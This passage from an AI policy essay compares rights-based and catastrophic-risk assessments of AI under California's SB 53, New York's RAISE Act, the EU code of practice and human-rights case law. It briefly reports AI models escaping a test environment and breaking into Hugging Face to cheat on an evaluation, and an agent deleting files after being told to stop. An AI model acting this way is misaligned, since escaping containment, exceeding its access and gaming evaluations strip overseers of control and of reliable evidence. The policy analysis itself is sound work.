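A survey participant can rate both kinds of harm ten out of ten, but a regulator's inspectors can't work on both at once. Suppose a regulator has 20 people working on discrimination by AI systems and moves five of them to biological weapons, leaving 15 on discrimination. If alarm about weapons instead persuades parliament to fund ten more posts, and the regulator divides them equally, 25 people will work on discrimination. Whether work on weapons crowds out work on discrimination therefore depends on whether the total number of staff grows, which a survey of public opinion can't establish. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction: the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they don't show what happens to funding, expertise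 and regulators' attention.

Legal priorities can also shift without any change in public opinion. Discrimination, for example, is not among the four risks that developers must always assess under the EU's code of practice.

Swoboda and colleagues split the institutional claim into four alleged effects of talk about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians legislating for future AI. They found little evidence that such talk causes any of these. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Funding for AI ethics organisations continued, and public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew.

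This evidence makes it unlikely that much attention was diverted up to 2024. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because ethics organisations might have received more money if nobody had talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible. They are also involved in the dispute themselves, since one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

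Kayser-Bril (2026) argues the opposite in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. He points out that European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

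The order of events fits his theory, but it also fits a simpler one, in which governments weakened the rules because they wanted investment. Other rights groups have blamed that motive. ARTICLE 19's *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* describes the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as a flurry of investment announcements and a shift towards deregulation. Access Now's *AI Action Summit* says that calls for deregulation and "innovation at all costs" dominate AI governance. A government with those priorities has little interest in rules about pandemics either. Newsom's reasons for his veto included the burden on California's AI companies. If this explanation is right, people worried about discrimination and people worried about catastrophe have both been losing because governments want investment.

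### What advocates said after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get data that would help them cheat on an evaluation. After this and other incidents, the heads of leading AI companies issued new warnings in September.

The clearest shift among digital rights groups came from Fight for the Future, which campaigns against AI surveillance and warfare. In its *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), director Evan Greer says people can't trust the companies but should believe their technology is dangerous. She mentions "AI agent swarms" doing immense harm, and wants regulation that deals with past and future harms together. A week earlier, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights had also warned of an existential threat,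 according to The New Indian Express' *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (2026). Greer's position differs sharply from Access Now's dismissal of science fiction in 2024, but she represents a different organisation, so this doesn't show that Access Now has changed its position.

Domino and Weedon took the Hugging Face breach as further support for a rights-based approach. They note that an outside investigation left governance out of its scope, even though it described several human design decisions that contributed to the breach. An OpenAI team had also noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May. These facts raise questions of accountability that a test of the model's abilities would not answer. Still, the design decisions mattered because the models could exploit them, and a much weaker model would probably have stayed inside the same environment.

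Others have barely changed their views. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview from October, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called claims of existential risk overblown and said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that companies are gaining control over the rules that should restrain them. She made much the same criticism in 2023. Access Now delivered its *Oral Statement* (2026) at a UN meeting in July, before the September warnings. The statement covers surveillance, warfare and the interests of the Global Majority, and does not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control.

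Rights groups do work on AI that kills people, but they approach it through military decisions. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "military kill chain", the process of finding and attacking targets. In May 2026, Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic for the first time about military uses of AI. An air strike fits the existing units of assessment even when it kills many people, because someone chose the target and investigators can often name the dead.

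The same units can lead to drastic conclusions about general-purpose models. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) examines popular tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, mainly against the rights to privacy, equality, free expression and freedom of thought. It calls for a ban on standalone generative AI systems built on unlawful web scraping, the mass collection of material from websites. Such a ban could take many of today's most capable models off the market, along with any help they might give someone making a weapon. But it would not cover a model trained only on lawfully obtained data, even if that model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus.

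## The view that two kinds of assessment should run side by side

Rights advocates and people worried about catastrophe are partly competing for space in the same assessment, and they might argue less if each had their own. Rights assessors would keep examining particular uses of AI, such as a city's fraud-scoring program, and counting affected people, decisions and infringements. Catastrophic risk assessors would identify events that could kill many people, capabilities that make those events more likely, and thresholds at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model.

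Legislators in California, New York and the EU have already divided the work in roughly this way. According to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act did not specifically address general-purpose models. Legislators added rules for them later, with criteria independent of those for AI systems.

### Reasons to separate them

Mantelero argues that an AI system's effect on rights depends on factors including the technology, the context of use, and the kinds of people it may affect. An assessor can establish all three for one employer's hiring program. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are harder to assess because they could affect every fundamental right. Rights impact assessments therefore work best once somebody has decided what an AI system is for.

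The two subjects also need different rules for deciding when a risk is low enough. In Mantelero's account, a product's usefulness does not make a high risk to a fundamental right acceptable, although rights can sometimes limit one another. A developer can't apply this rule to the chance of a pandemic, because building capable models at all means accepting some remaining risk. If an assessor used one rule for both, either a city could tolerate some discrimination in exchange for savings, or no capable model would pass.

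Separate lists would also address one of the rights advocates' complaints, because the severity rule always ranks a possible pandemic above a wrongly suspended benefit when both are on the same list. Separation would not settle the argument about budgets, since a regulator would still have to divide its inspectors between the two assessments.

### Events, capabilities and thresholds in law

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to a very large harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage property worth over $1 billion. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

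- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An assessor can apply this definition without naming a victim or identifying a decision made about that person. The words "materially contribute" also allow for a long causal chain, because the developer doesn't have to be the main cause of the deaths.

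The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". This is close to a legal version of uplift, since it discounts what an attacker could have learned without AI. But a developer can't discount what a competitor's chatbot would have told the attacker, as some companies might otherwise do. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the whole industry.

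Britain's safety regulator sets a maximum frequency along with its figure of 50 deaths, but California sets only a number of casualties. A lawyer has to decide how likely a risk must be to count as "material", and large developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. California's number is also somewhat arbitrary. An earlier draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

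New York's RAISE Act will use the same definition when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also makes their duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, as a division of labour between the two kinds of assessment requires. A company that has finished its catastrophic risk assessment must still obey discrimination law.

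The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the EU's approach. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories write scenarios for each risk they identify and set their own "systemic risk tiers". The appendices, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, define the four risks every signatory must assess. The table compares the American and European units.

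| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A single incident | Scenarios that the developer writes for each risk |
| Weapons | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one | Making an attack significantly easier or more damaging |
| Loss of control | A model evades its developer or user, with casualties or damage above the threshold | People can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
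| Cyberattacks | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Manipulation | Not included | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No figure |
| Models | General-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train | The most capable general-purpose models, with a presumption above 10²⁵ calculations |

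A small failure would count differently under the two definitions of loss of control. The Medicare breach killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it falls below the American threshold. A signatory to the EU code would have more reason to study it, because the code directs developers to consider serious incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models, when they look for risks.

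### Fundamental rights in the EU code

Signatories to the code must always assess the four named risks. They must also compile their own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on examples such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and then decide which of these are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

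A developer therefore has to assess biological weapons in every case, but it has to assess discrimination in full only if it first concludes that discrimination meets those conditions. Critics say that this sidelines fundamental rights. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, discrimination was on the compulsory list until the third draft, published in March 2025, moved it to an optional one. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) blamed a narrow reading of the AI Act. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), complained that the draft included rights only "on an informational basis".

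The final version is somewhat stronger than the draft they criticized, because signatories now have to draw on the examples when they compile their lists. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. But Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, still find a "fundamental rights gap" and doubt that developers and regulators will look much beyond the four named risks.

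Hacker and colleagues consider several readings of the word "specific" and conclude that, as the law stands, a risk counts as systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. A new model that discriminates as much as older ones would then pose no systemic risk of discrimination, however severe the discrimination was. They think the Act should drop this condition, because less advanced models can also do widespread harm. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter instead asked the Commission to confirm that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the most advanced models.

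Supporters of two assessments can defend the drafters by saying that discrimination is not mainly a frontier problem and belongs in the other assessment. That defence holds only if the other assessment takes place. The EU's rules for the most capable new models began to apply in August 2025, but deployers do not have to assess rights impacts under Article 27 until December 2027.

### A biased model in two thousand workplaces

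A model that discriminates across millions of uses is a hard case for this division. Suppose that 2,000 employers use the same general-purpose model to screen 1,000 job applicants each, 200 of whom belong to an ethnic minority. Without bias, 10% of the minority applicants would get an interview, but the model reduces that to 9%.

An assessor applying the American definition would find nothing to report, because nobody dies, the harm doesn't come from a single incident, and the definition doesn't cover unfair screening. This would be true even if the lost wages came to a billion dollars.

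Under the EU code, the answer would depend on the developer's judgement. Hacker and colleagues argue that discrimination on this scale is a systemic risk. People use advanced models more widely and trust them more, and some research finds that implicit bias increases with model size. Biased hiring also affects the EU market by keeping workers out of jobs that suit them. But Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on size and bias is mixed, so a developer could study the same research and leave discrimination out.

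An employer's rights assessment would use the right units but have too little data. Each employer would interview about 18 minority applicants instead of the expected 20. Chance alone would produce a shortfall at least that large more than a third of the time. Across all the employers, 4,000 people would lose interviews, which chance could not plausibly explain. Many private employers would not have to do the assessment, because Article 27 covers only certain deployers.

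The model's developer could find the bias much more easily by submitting thousands of identical applications under different names. A company that sells hiring software built on the model could also pool results from its customers. Mantelero points out that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider fundamental rights in their own risk management. The case therefore counts against having hazard assessors examine models and rights assessors examine uses, because someone has to assess a general-purpose model for discrimination too. It makes more sense to divide the work by type of harm.

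### A biology tool with two hundred users

Suppose a university releases a small model, trained only on viral genomes, that predicts which mutations would help a virus evade immunity. Only two hundred vaccine researchers use it, but if misused, it could contribute to a pandemic.

A rights assessor would find few direct users and no sign that the tool treats any of them badly. The people at risk are everyone else, which raises the problems with the frontier-model template again. A hazard assessor would be much more likely to notice the danger, because a hazard assessment starts from what the tool can do, and one malicious user could be enough to cause the harm. The EU code lists "asymmetric impact", meaning that a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm, among the features that make a risk systemic.

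Yet no developer would have to assess this tool under any of the three instruments. California and New York cover only foundation models, which they define as trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The tool meets none of these conditions and would use far less computing power than the threshold. The EU code also covers only general-purpose models. New York exempts academic research on AI models by accredited colleges and universities in the state, so a New York university's tool could be exempt even if it met the other conditions.

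California's legislature recognised part of the problem when it found that foundation models that are behind the frontier, or that come from smaller companies, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. But a specialised biology tool is not a foundation model, whatever its size. The state's annual review of its definitions, due to begin by January 2027, will cover which foundation models count as frontier models, and reviewers have no instruction to look beyond foundation models.

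An assessment could still cover the tool indirectly. The American laws could apply if a frontier model operated the tool for a novice and materially contributed to the harm. The EU code likewise treats access to tools, including other AI models, as a source of risk. Neither would cover a trained virologist who used the biology tool directly.

Legislators could close this gap by making the duty depend on a dangerous capability instead of generality and computing power. But California wants definitions that developers can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. A developer can estimate its computing needs in advance, whereas it may not know a tool is dangerous until it has built and tested it.

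### Passing findings between assessors

Suppose a rights assessor investigates a complaint that an AI agent deleted a customer's files after the customer told it to stop. The assessor would record the harm to the customer, but the incident is also evidence about loss of control. The EU code requires developers to consider information from monitoring and incidents when they identify risks, so they can use this evidence. It also encourages them to cooperate with companies that build on their models and with civil society groups.

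Hazard assessors would also have findings to pass to rights assessors. If tests show that a model can help make a pathogen, the developer may block users who ask suspicious questions. Each block is a decision about an identifiable person, and some of those people will be students or vaccine researchers. If the filter wrongly blocks researchers from some countries more often than those from others, a rights assessor should investigate it like any other case of discrimination.

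Secrecy would make this exchange harder. California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, and its public records law does not cover reports on the risks of their internal use of models. There are good reasons to hide the details of a weapons test, but a rights assessor outside the company might never learn that the model has a dangerous capability.

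Hacker and colleagues propose a "reciprocal risk analysis" for AI built into large online platforms. Platform assessors would consider how AI changes the platform's risks, model assessors would consider how the platform spreads the model's errors, and both would look for risks that arise only from the combination. Rights and hazard assessors could work in much the same way.

One objection is that each assessor will assume the other has dealt with any difficult issues. EU law already makes this possible. When a large platform includes a general-purpose model, a recital in the AI Act presumes that the platform's risk management under the Digital Services Act also satisfies the AI Act. The presumption fails if significant risks not covered by the Digital Services Act "emerge and are identified", but it gives both assessors less reason to look for them.

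Mantelero describes a similar problem between providers and deployers. A provider can leave some remaining risks to rights for the deployer to handle, while a deployer can in similar cases rely on the provider's earlier assessment. He says the Act does not properly set out how information should pass between them, and he would have preferred a clear duty to disclose it. Without one, both could follow the rules and still leave a risk unexamined.

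Harms that build up slowly are especially easy to miss. Uuk and colleagues concluded that systemic risks from AI tend to be cumulative and rarely have a single source. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 60 people in 60 separate conversations, California's definition would not apply, and an assessor looking at one clinic might see only one death. Companies' safety frameworks are unlikely to catch these harms either, because Stelling and colleagues scored most of them near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

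A combined form would not guarantee better answers, as the empty boxes in the frontier-model template show. But anyone who reads that form can see what is missing, while noticing a gap between two assessments requires reading both. A company could make one person responsible for a complete list of hazards, and require whoever finds a hazard to remain responsible for it until the other team accepts it in writing. This would be harder to arrange between companies. New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe, and accepting the hazard in writing would weaken that argument.

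## Whether a risk to people who cannot be named can infringe a right

A developer that releases a model that raises the chance of a pandemic might infringe people's rights on the day of release, or only once someone dies. Critics of rights assessments rely on the view that someone must die first, because an assessor would then have no infringement to count until it was too late. The UN Human Rights Committee said in its 2018 comment on the right to life that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies, which gives some support to the view that the release itself can infringe rights.

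Two features of a catastrophic risk make the first answer difficult. Nobody knows who the victims would be, and the harm probably won't happen. These problems often occur together, but they are different. A factory that poisons a river may be certain to kill a few of the million people downstream, though nobody can say which. If a man lives alone below an old dam, we know who the victim would be, but the dam will probably hold. Since the 1990s, European judges have become much more willing to protect people when nobody can say which of them will be harmed, but they have done far less when the harm is unlikely.

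### The Osman test

In 1988, a London schoolteacher who had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, shot and wounded the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had failed to act on months of warning signs. They took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have broken the European Convention on Human Rights.

*Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) set the test that courts still use for many failures to protect life. A state breaches its duty if the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of "an identified individual or individuals" and did not take reasonable measures to avoid it. The Osman family lost on this point because the Court found no stage at which the police should have realised that a teacher posed such a risk.

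The test suits a threat against one family, because the police can guard a person only if they know whom to guard. If courts applied it to every risk, it would exclude almost every victim of a future pandemic. But the Court relaxed it four years later in *Mastromatteo v. Italy*, after bank robbers, some of them prisoners on release schemes, killed a man they came across during their escape, whom nobody could have identified beforehand. The Court held that the state also had a duty to protect society in general from dangerous prisoners, but it found no breach because the authorities had no warning that these prisoners would kill.

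A government can therefore have a duty to act on a warning about an attacker, even if it doesn't know who the victims would be. The closest AI equivalent is a government learning that a particular user is trying to get a model's help with a deadly virus. *Mastromatteo* would support a duty to act, whoever the user's targets were. It gives much less support to a duty to keep a model off the market because some unknown person might misuse it.

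### Two nuclear plants and an atoll

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997) concerned ten people who lived within five kilometres of the Mühleberg nuclear power station and had opposed a new operating licence for it. They said the plant had serious construction defects and an unusually high risk of an accident. The Swiss government dismissed their objections, along with thousands of others, and the residents could not appeal to a Swiss court. They complained that this breached Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives people access to a court in disputes over their civil rights.

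The Court accepted that they were victims who could bring the case, and that Swiss law gave them a right to protection of their physical integrity. But they lost by twelve votes to eight because they had not proved that they personally faced a serious danger that was also "specific and, above all, imminent". The Court said that without such a danger, the link between the licence and their rights was too remote.

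The residents of Mühleberg most at risk were easy to identify. Seven of the dissenting judges noted that the authorities had already given iodine tablets to people in the zone nearest the plant, including the ten applicants, while everyone further away would receive them only after an incident. The applicants lost because they could not show that an accident was imminent enough.

In *Case of Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint about another Swiss plant, Beznau II. This time the neighbours had a detailed report in which a German institute argued that the safety systems were badly flawed by the standards of newer reactors. The government relied on its own safety inspectors and on a probabilistic analysis that found an accident unlikely. By twelve votes to five, the Court reached the same result as before. It added that the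 neighbours were really complaining about nuclear power in general, which each country should decide on through its democratic processes.

The five dissenters replied that it is virtually impossible to prove imminent danger from an installation of this kind, since past disasters had been unforeseeable or at least unforeseen. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year. A neighbour could not show on an ordinary day that a meltdown was imminent, and quite possibly could not show it even the day before one happened. A test based on imminence will therefore miss rare disasters even when someone has estimated their probability correctly.

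Both cases were about access to a court, so neither established that a small risk can never infringe the right to life. But in *Athanassoglou*, the Court also relied on remoteness to conclude that the neighbours had no arguable claim that the licensing decision itself violated their right to life.

The UN Human Rights Committee applied a similar standard to nuclear weapons testing in *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996). Two residents of Tahiti challenged France's decision to resume underground tests on the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa. France carried out six tests while the case was pending. The residents feared cancer and contaminated fish, and argued that further blasts could crack the atolls and cause a catastrophic accident. Their lawyer conceded that it was too early to measure the contamination, partly because cancers can take 10 to 30 years to appear.

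Under the UN Human Rights Committee's test, a claimant must show that a state has already affected their enjoyment of a right or that there is "a real threat" that it will. The two residents had not done so. The Committee said that scientists disagreed sharply about the danger of a catastrophic accident and that it could not determine who was right. This reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants to bring a claim about loss of control over AI. If a committee treats expert disagreement as a reason not to find a real threat, it will rarely find one in a new technology.

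### Older Swiss women and the Land of Fires

In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered climate change, a harm that threatens everyone and has already begun. Four older women and an association argued that Switzerland was doing too little to reduce emissions and that heatwaves endangered their health. The association had more than 2,000 members, all women, with an average age of 73.

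The Court sometimes lets people complain about a general measure if they belong to a class that the measure puts at risk. It refused to apply that rule to climate change because the class would include "virtually anybody". An individual must instead show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for personal protection. The four women did not meet this test. The Court accepted that older women are especially vulnerable to heat, but it found that none of them had a critical medical condition that ordinary precautions or Switzerland's adaptation measures could not relieve.

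The association won without having to show that any of its members would have qualified as a victim. It had to show that it was lawfully established, existed to defend the rights of its members or other affected people, and was qualified to represent those under threat. The Court held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had not set a carbon budget or otherwise quantified its limits on emissions. The Court left open whether the right to life also applied.

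A claim about climate change can therefore succeed even if no individual before the Court counts as a victim, provided that an organisation represents the people at risk. *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* (Sefkow-Werner, 2025) contrasts the high threshold for individuals with the mostly formal criteria for the association. This difference makes more sense if the rules are meant to let one representative case through without admitting millions of others than if they are meant to measure how badly a risk affects someone.

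The European Court of Human Rights relaxed its approach to causation more than its approach to probability. It said that harm need not be strictly imminent if it is "real and highly probable (or virtually certain)" unless the authorities act. On causation, Switzerland could not excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions, and the association did not have to prove that better policies would have prevented the harm. It was enough that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the damage. A government might face the same reasoning if it argued that regulating its own AI developers was pointless because foreign models were just as dangerous.

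The following year, the European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) dealt with pollution in the Terra dei Fuochi (Land of Fires), 90 municipalities around Naples and Caserta with about 2.9 million inhabitants. Criminal groups, businesses and individuals had illegally dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste there for decades. ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025) reports that the authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s and also knew that cancer and mortality rates were rising.

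The Court did not require proof that the pollution had caused particular applicants' illnesses, although Italy argued that nobody had proved such a link. It accepted that there was a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, and held that the risk was imminent for the applicants because they had lived for a considerable time in municipalities on the official list. Scientific uncertainty about the effect on any one of them did not remove the state's duty to protect them. Strasbourg Observers, a legal blog, notes that this was the first pollution case in which the Court found a violation of the right to life.

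The successful applicants were named individuals, but they did not have to show that the waste had made them ill or would do so. Where they lived connected them to the danger, and many other long-term residents of the area could have made the same argument. The Court rejected nine applicants for lack of evidence that they or their relatives had lived in the affected areas. It also rejected all five associations, since it had allowed an association to sue in the Swiss case only because of the special features of climate change.

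These judgments would be of little help to someone challenging a government's decision to allow the release of a frontier model. A possible pandemic threatens people everywhere, so no list of municipalities could identify the claimants, and an association could not rely on the exception for climate change. Probability would be a bigger obstacle. Heatwaves have already killed tens of thousands of people in Europe, and cancer rates in the Land of Fires were rising, whereas a one-in-a-million annual chance of a pandemic is far from "highly probable". A claimant would have a much better case with good evidence that a catastrophe was likely within a few years, which would require the kind of estimate that hazard assessors try to produce.

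### When nothing goes wrong

Courts have practical reasons to limit who can sue, so a rejected claim does not prove that no right was at stake. Philosophers have asked more directly whether someone can infringe a right just by creating a risk.

Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. Most people would say that he wronged her. Suppose instead that a woman lights her gas stove, which adds a tiny chance of an explosion that would kill her neighbour. Hardly anyone would say that she infringed the neighbour's rights. A principle that explains both judgements is hard to find.

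People may have a right not to be harmed but no separate right not to be put at risk. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that people have claims against being harmed, but she was much more doubtful that they have a general claim against having risks imposed on them. On a view like this, the man with the revolver behaved appallingly but did not infringe the stranger's claim not to be harmed. A company that recklessly released a dangerous model would infringe people's right to life only if the disaster happened. If it didn't, a government could still punish the company for recklessness, as it punishes drunk drivers who get home safely, but a rights assessment would have no infringement to record.

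Another possibility is that creating a risk infringes a right once the risk is large enough. Robert Nozick considered this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asking how small the chance of a rights violation must be before imposing that chance no longer violates a right. The cut-off could be lower for worse harms, so that a one-in-a-hundred chance of a bruise is acceptable and the same chance of death is not. Nozick thought it was difficult to set any such cut-off within a theory of natural rights.

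A cut-off for each person also ignores how many people are exposed. If the cut-off were a one-in-a-million annual chance of death, a developer could expose all 8 billion people to a one-in-ten-million annual chance without infringing anyone's right, although the expected number of deaths would be 800 a year. Exposing one neighbour to a two-in-a-million annual chance would infringe a right, with an expected 0.000002 deaths a year.

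In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek offers a reason to count the risk itself. He argues that people have an interest in autonomy, which includes having a range of acceptable options, and that imposing a risk can take some of these away. If someone sets a trap on a path, a walker loses that path as a safe option, even if she goes another way and the trap never closes. On this account, the sleeping stranger has a complaint against the man with the revolver, and a rights assessor would not have to wait for a death.

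The comparison with a trap works well for a polluted town, where parents have to choose between moving away and exposing their children to toxic smoke. It works less well for a very small chance of a pandemic. Someone whose annual risk of death rises by one in a million still has nearly all the options she had before, and will probably make the same choices. But she cannot avoid the risk by taking another path, because a pandemic could reach her anywhere. Oberdiek does not claim that every risk is wrong, a claim that would rule out driving and gas stoves. An assessor who adopted his view would still have to decide which risks a developer could justify to the people exposed to them.

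### Three vaccines for a million children

Philosophers who think a policy must be justifiable to each person disagree about whether to judge it by each person's prospects beforehand (the ex ante view) or by the harm that someone will in fact suffer (the ex post view). The difference matters most for statistical victims, people who will be harmed if a risk materialises but whom nobody can identify beforehand.

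This example adapts one from Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) and adds a third vaccine. A virus will kill a million children unless a health minister chooses one vaccine for all of them. Vaccine A saves every child but leaves each with a permanently lame leg. Vaccine B gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and otherwise doesn't work, and it succeeds or fails independently for each child. Vaccine C gives each child the same chances as B, but it comes from a single batch that works for everyone or for nobody.

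| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B | Vaccine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each child's chance of death | None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Likely range of deaths | 0 | 900 to 1,100 | 0, or 1 time in 1,000 a million |
| Chance that at least one child dies | None | Practically certain | 1 in 1,000 |

Frick defends the ex ante view. Suppose every parent, thinking only of their own child, would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death to avoid a lame leg that is otherwise certain. The minister can then justify B to each family separately, including those whose children will die, because beforehand the risk was worth taking for every child.

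Critics answer that about 1,000 children who would have lived with A will die with B. Each of them loses far more than any other child would lose by having a lame leg, and the minister's ignorance of their names doesn't make their deaths less bad. In *Decide As You Would with Full Information!* (2013), Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve suppose that the minister could see a list of the children for whom B will fail. They argue that if she would then refuse to let those children die to spare the others a lame leg, she should refuse now, because she already knows that the list would contain about 1,000 names.

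Frick agrees that a list of the children's names would make a difference. Once the minister knows who the children are, she can no longer tell their parents that B is a good bet, because it offers those children nothing. Before that, she can truthfully say it to everyone. Uncomfortably, his view would give a minister who wanted to use B a reason not to run a cheap genetic test that could identify the 1,000 children. An assessor who judged a product only by its average user's prospects would have a similar reason not to find out who was most vulnerable.

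The critics seem to have the better argument about harms that are almost certain to happen to somebody. If a chatbot's medical advice will kill about ten of its millions of users each year, those people are victims whether or not the developer can name them. An assessor who left them out because each user's risk was tiny would miss real deaths.

Vaccine C resembles a catastrophic AI hazard much more closely, and the critics' argument is much weaker when applied to it. If the minister could see the list for C, there would be a 999 in 1,000 chance that it was blank. She therefore doesn't know that she would reject C if she had full information, and she would very probably choose it. If she weighs a child's death by the chance that any child will die, her objection to C is a thousand times weaker than her objection to B, even though C is the only vaccine that could kill all million children.

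The ex ante view can't distinguish B from C, because each child's prospects are the same under both. Neither approach gives the minister a special reason to worry about C if she considers one child at a time. To find such a reason, she has to consider how many children would die together, as safety engineers do when they measure societal risk.

### Standing to sue and what an assessor may record

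The nuclear cases apply a rule about who can sue, so they don't mean that a rights assessment should exclude remote risks to unnamed people. The Convention does not allow an *actio popularis*, a claim that someone brings on behalf of the public without being directly affected. In the Swiss climate case, the European Court of Human Rights explained that too broad a definition of a victim would let people use the courts to change general policy and could upset the separation of powers. It also described its work as reactive by nature.

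These reasons for restraint don't apply to an assessor. Adding a risk to a report doesn't overrule a parliament or oblige anyone to pay damages, and assessors do most of their work before anything has gone wrong. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should assess potential impacts as well as actual ones.

The UN Human Rights Committee dismissed the case against the French nuclear tests because neither of the residents who brought it was a victim, but it repeated in the same decision that nuclear weapons are among the greatest threats to the right to life. An assessor could treat the risk of AI helping someone build weapons in the same way, by listing the right to life, describing the people exposed as the general population, and stating that no identified person yet has a claim.

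Judges have told governments to assess risks to whole populations. In the Land of Fires case, the European Court of Human Rights said that the authorities' first duty was to assess the pollution comprehensively by identifying the affected areas and the extent of the contamination. It called investigating and assessing the risk one of the most important parts of the duty to protect life. A few dozen people brought the case, but Italy could not have made this assessment by studying only them.

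The climate judgment also repeated that authorities making complex environmental decisions must carry out appropriate studies to predict and evaluate harmful effects in advance, and that the public must have access to the conclusions. Authorities do not need complete data on every point before they decide. A government that applied these principles to AI could require developers to test for dangerous capabilities while the likelihood of an attack was still uncertain. For security reasons, it would probably have to limit what the developers published.

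Recording a risk is still weaker than having a right to challenge it. The residents of the Land of Fires obtained a binding judgment that gave Italy two years to take general measures. But if a company reports a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic and does nothing, there may be nobody who can take it to court. The remedy box in the frontier-model template was empty for much the same reason. A legislature could fill it by giving a regulator, or an association like the Swiss one, the power to demand a review of the release without first identifying a victim.

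## Whether future generations can be affected parties

Most of the people who would lose out if humanity went extinct have not been born. Suppose that 100 million people a year would otherwise be born for the next 10,000 years. That is a trillion people, compared with about 8 billion alive today. A one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 8,000 present lives and a million future ones. Including future people in an assessment therefore makes the expected loss more than a hundred times larger.

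The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone, and argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. A lasting loss of control over AI would also affect people born later, but it poses a different problem for a rights assessor because most of those people would still exist.

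### The non-identity problem

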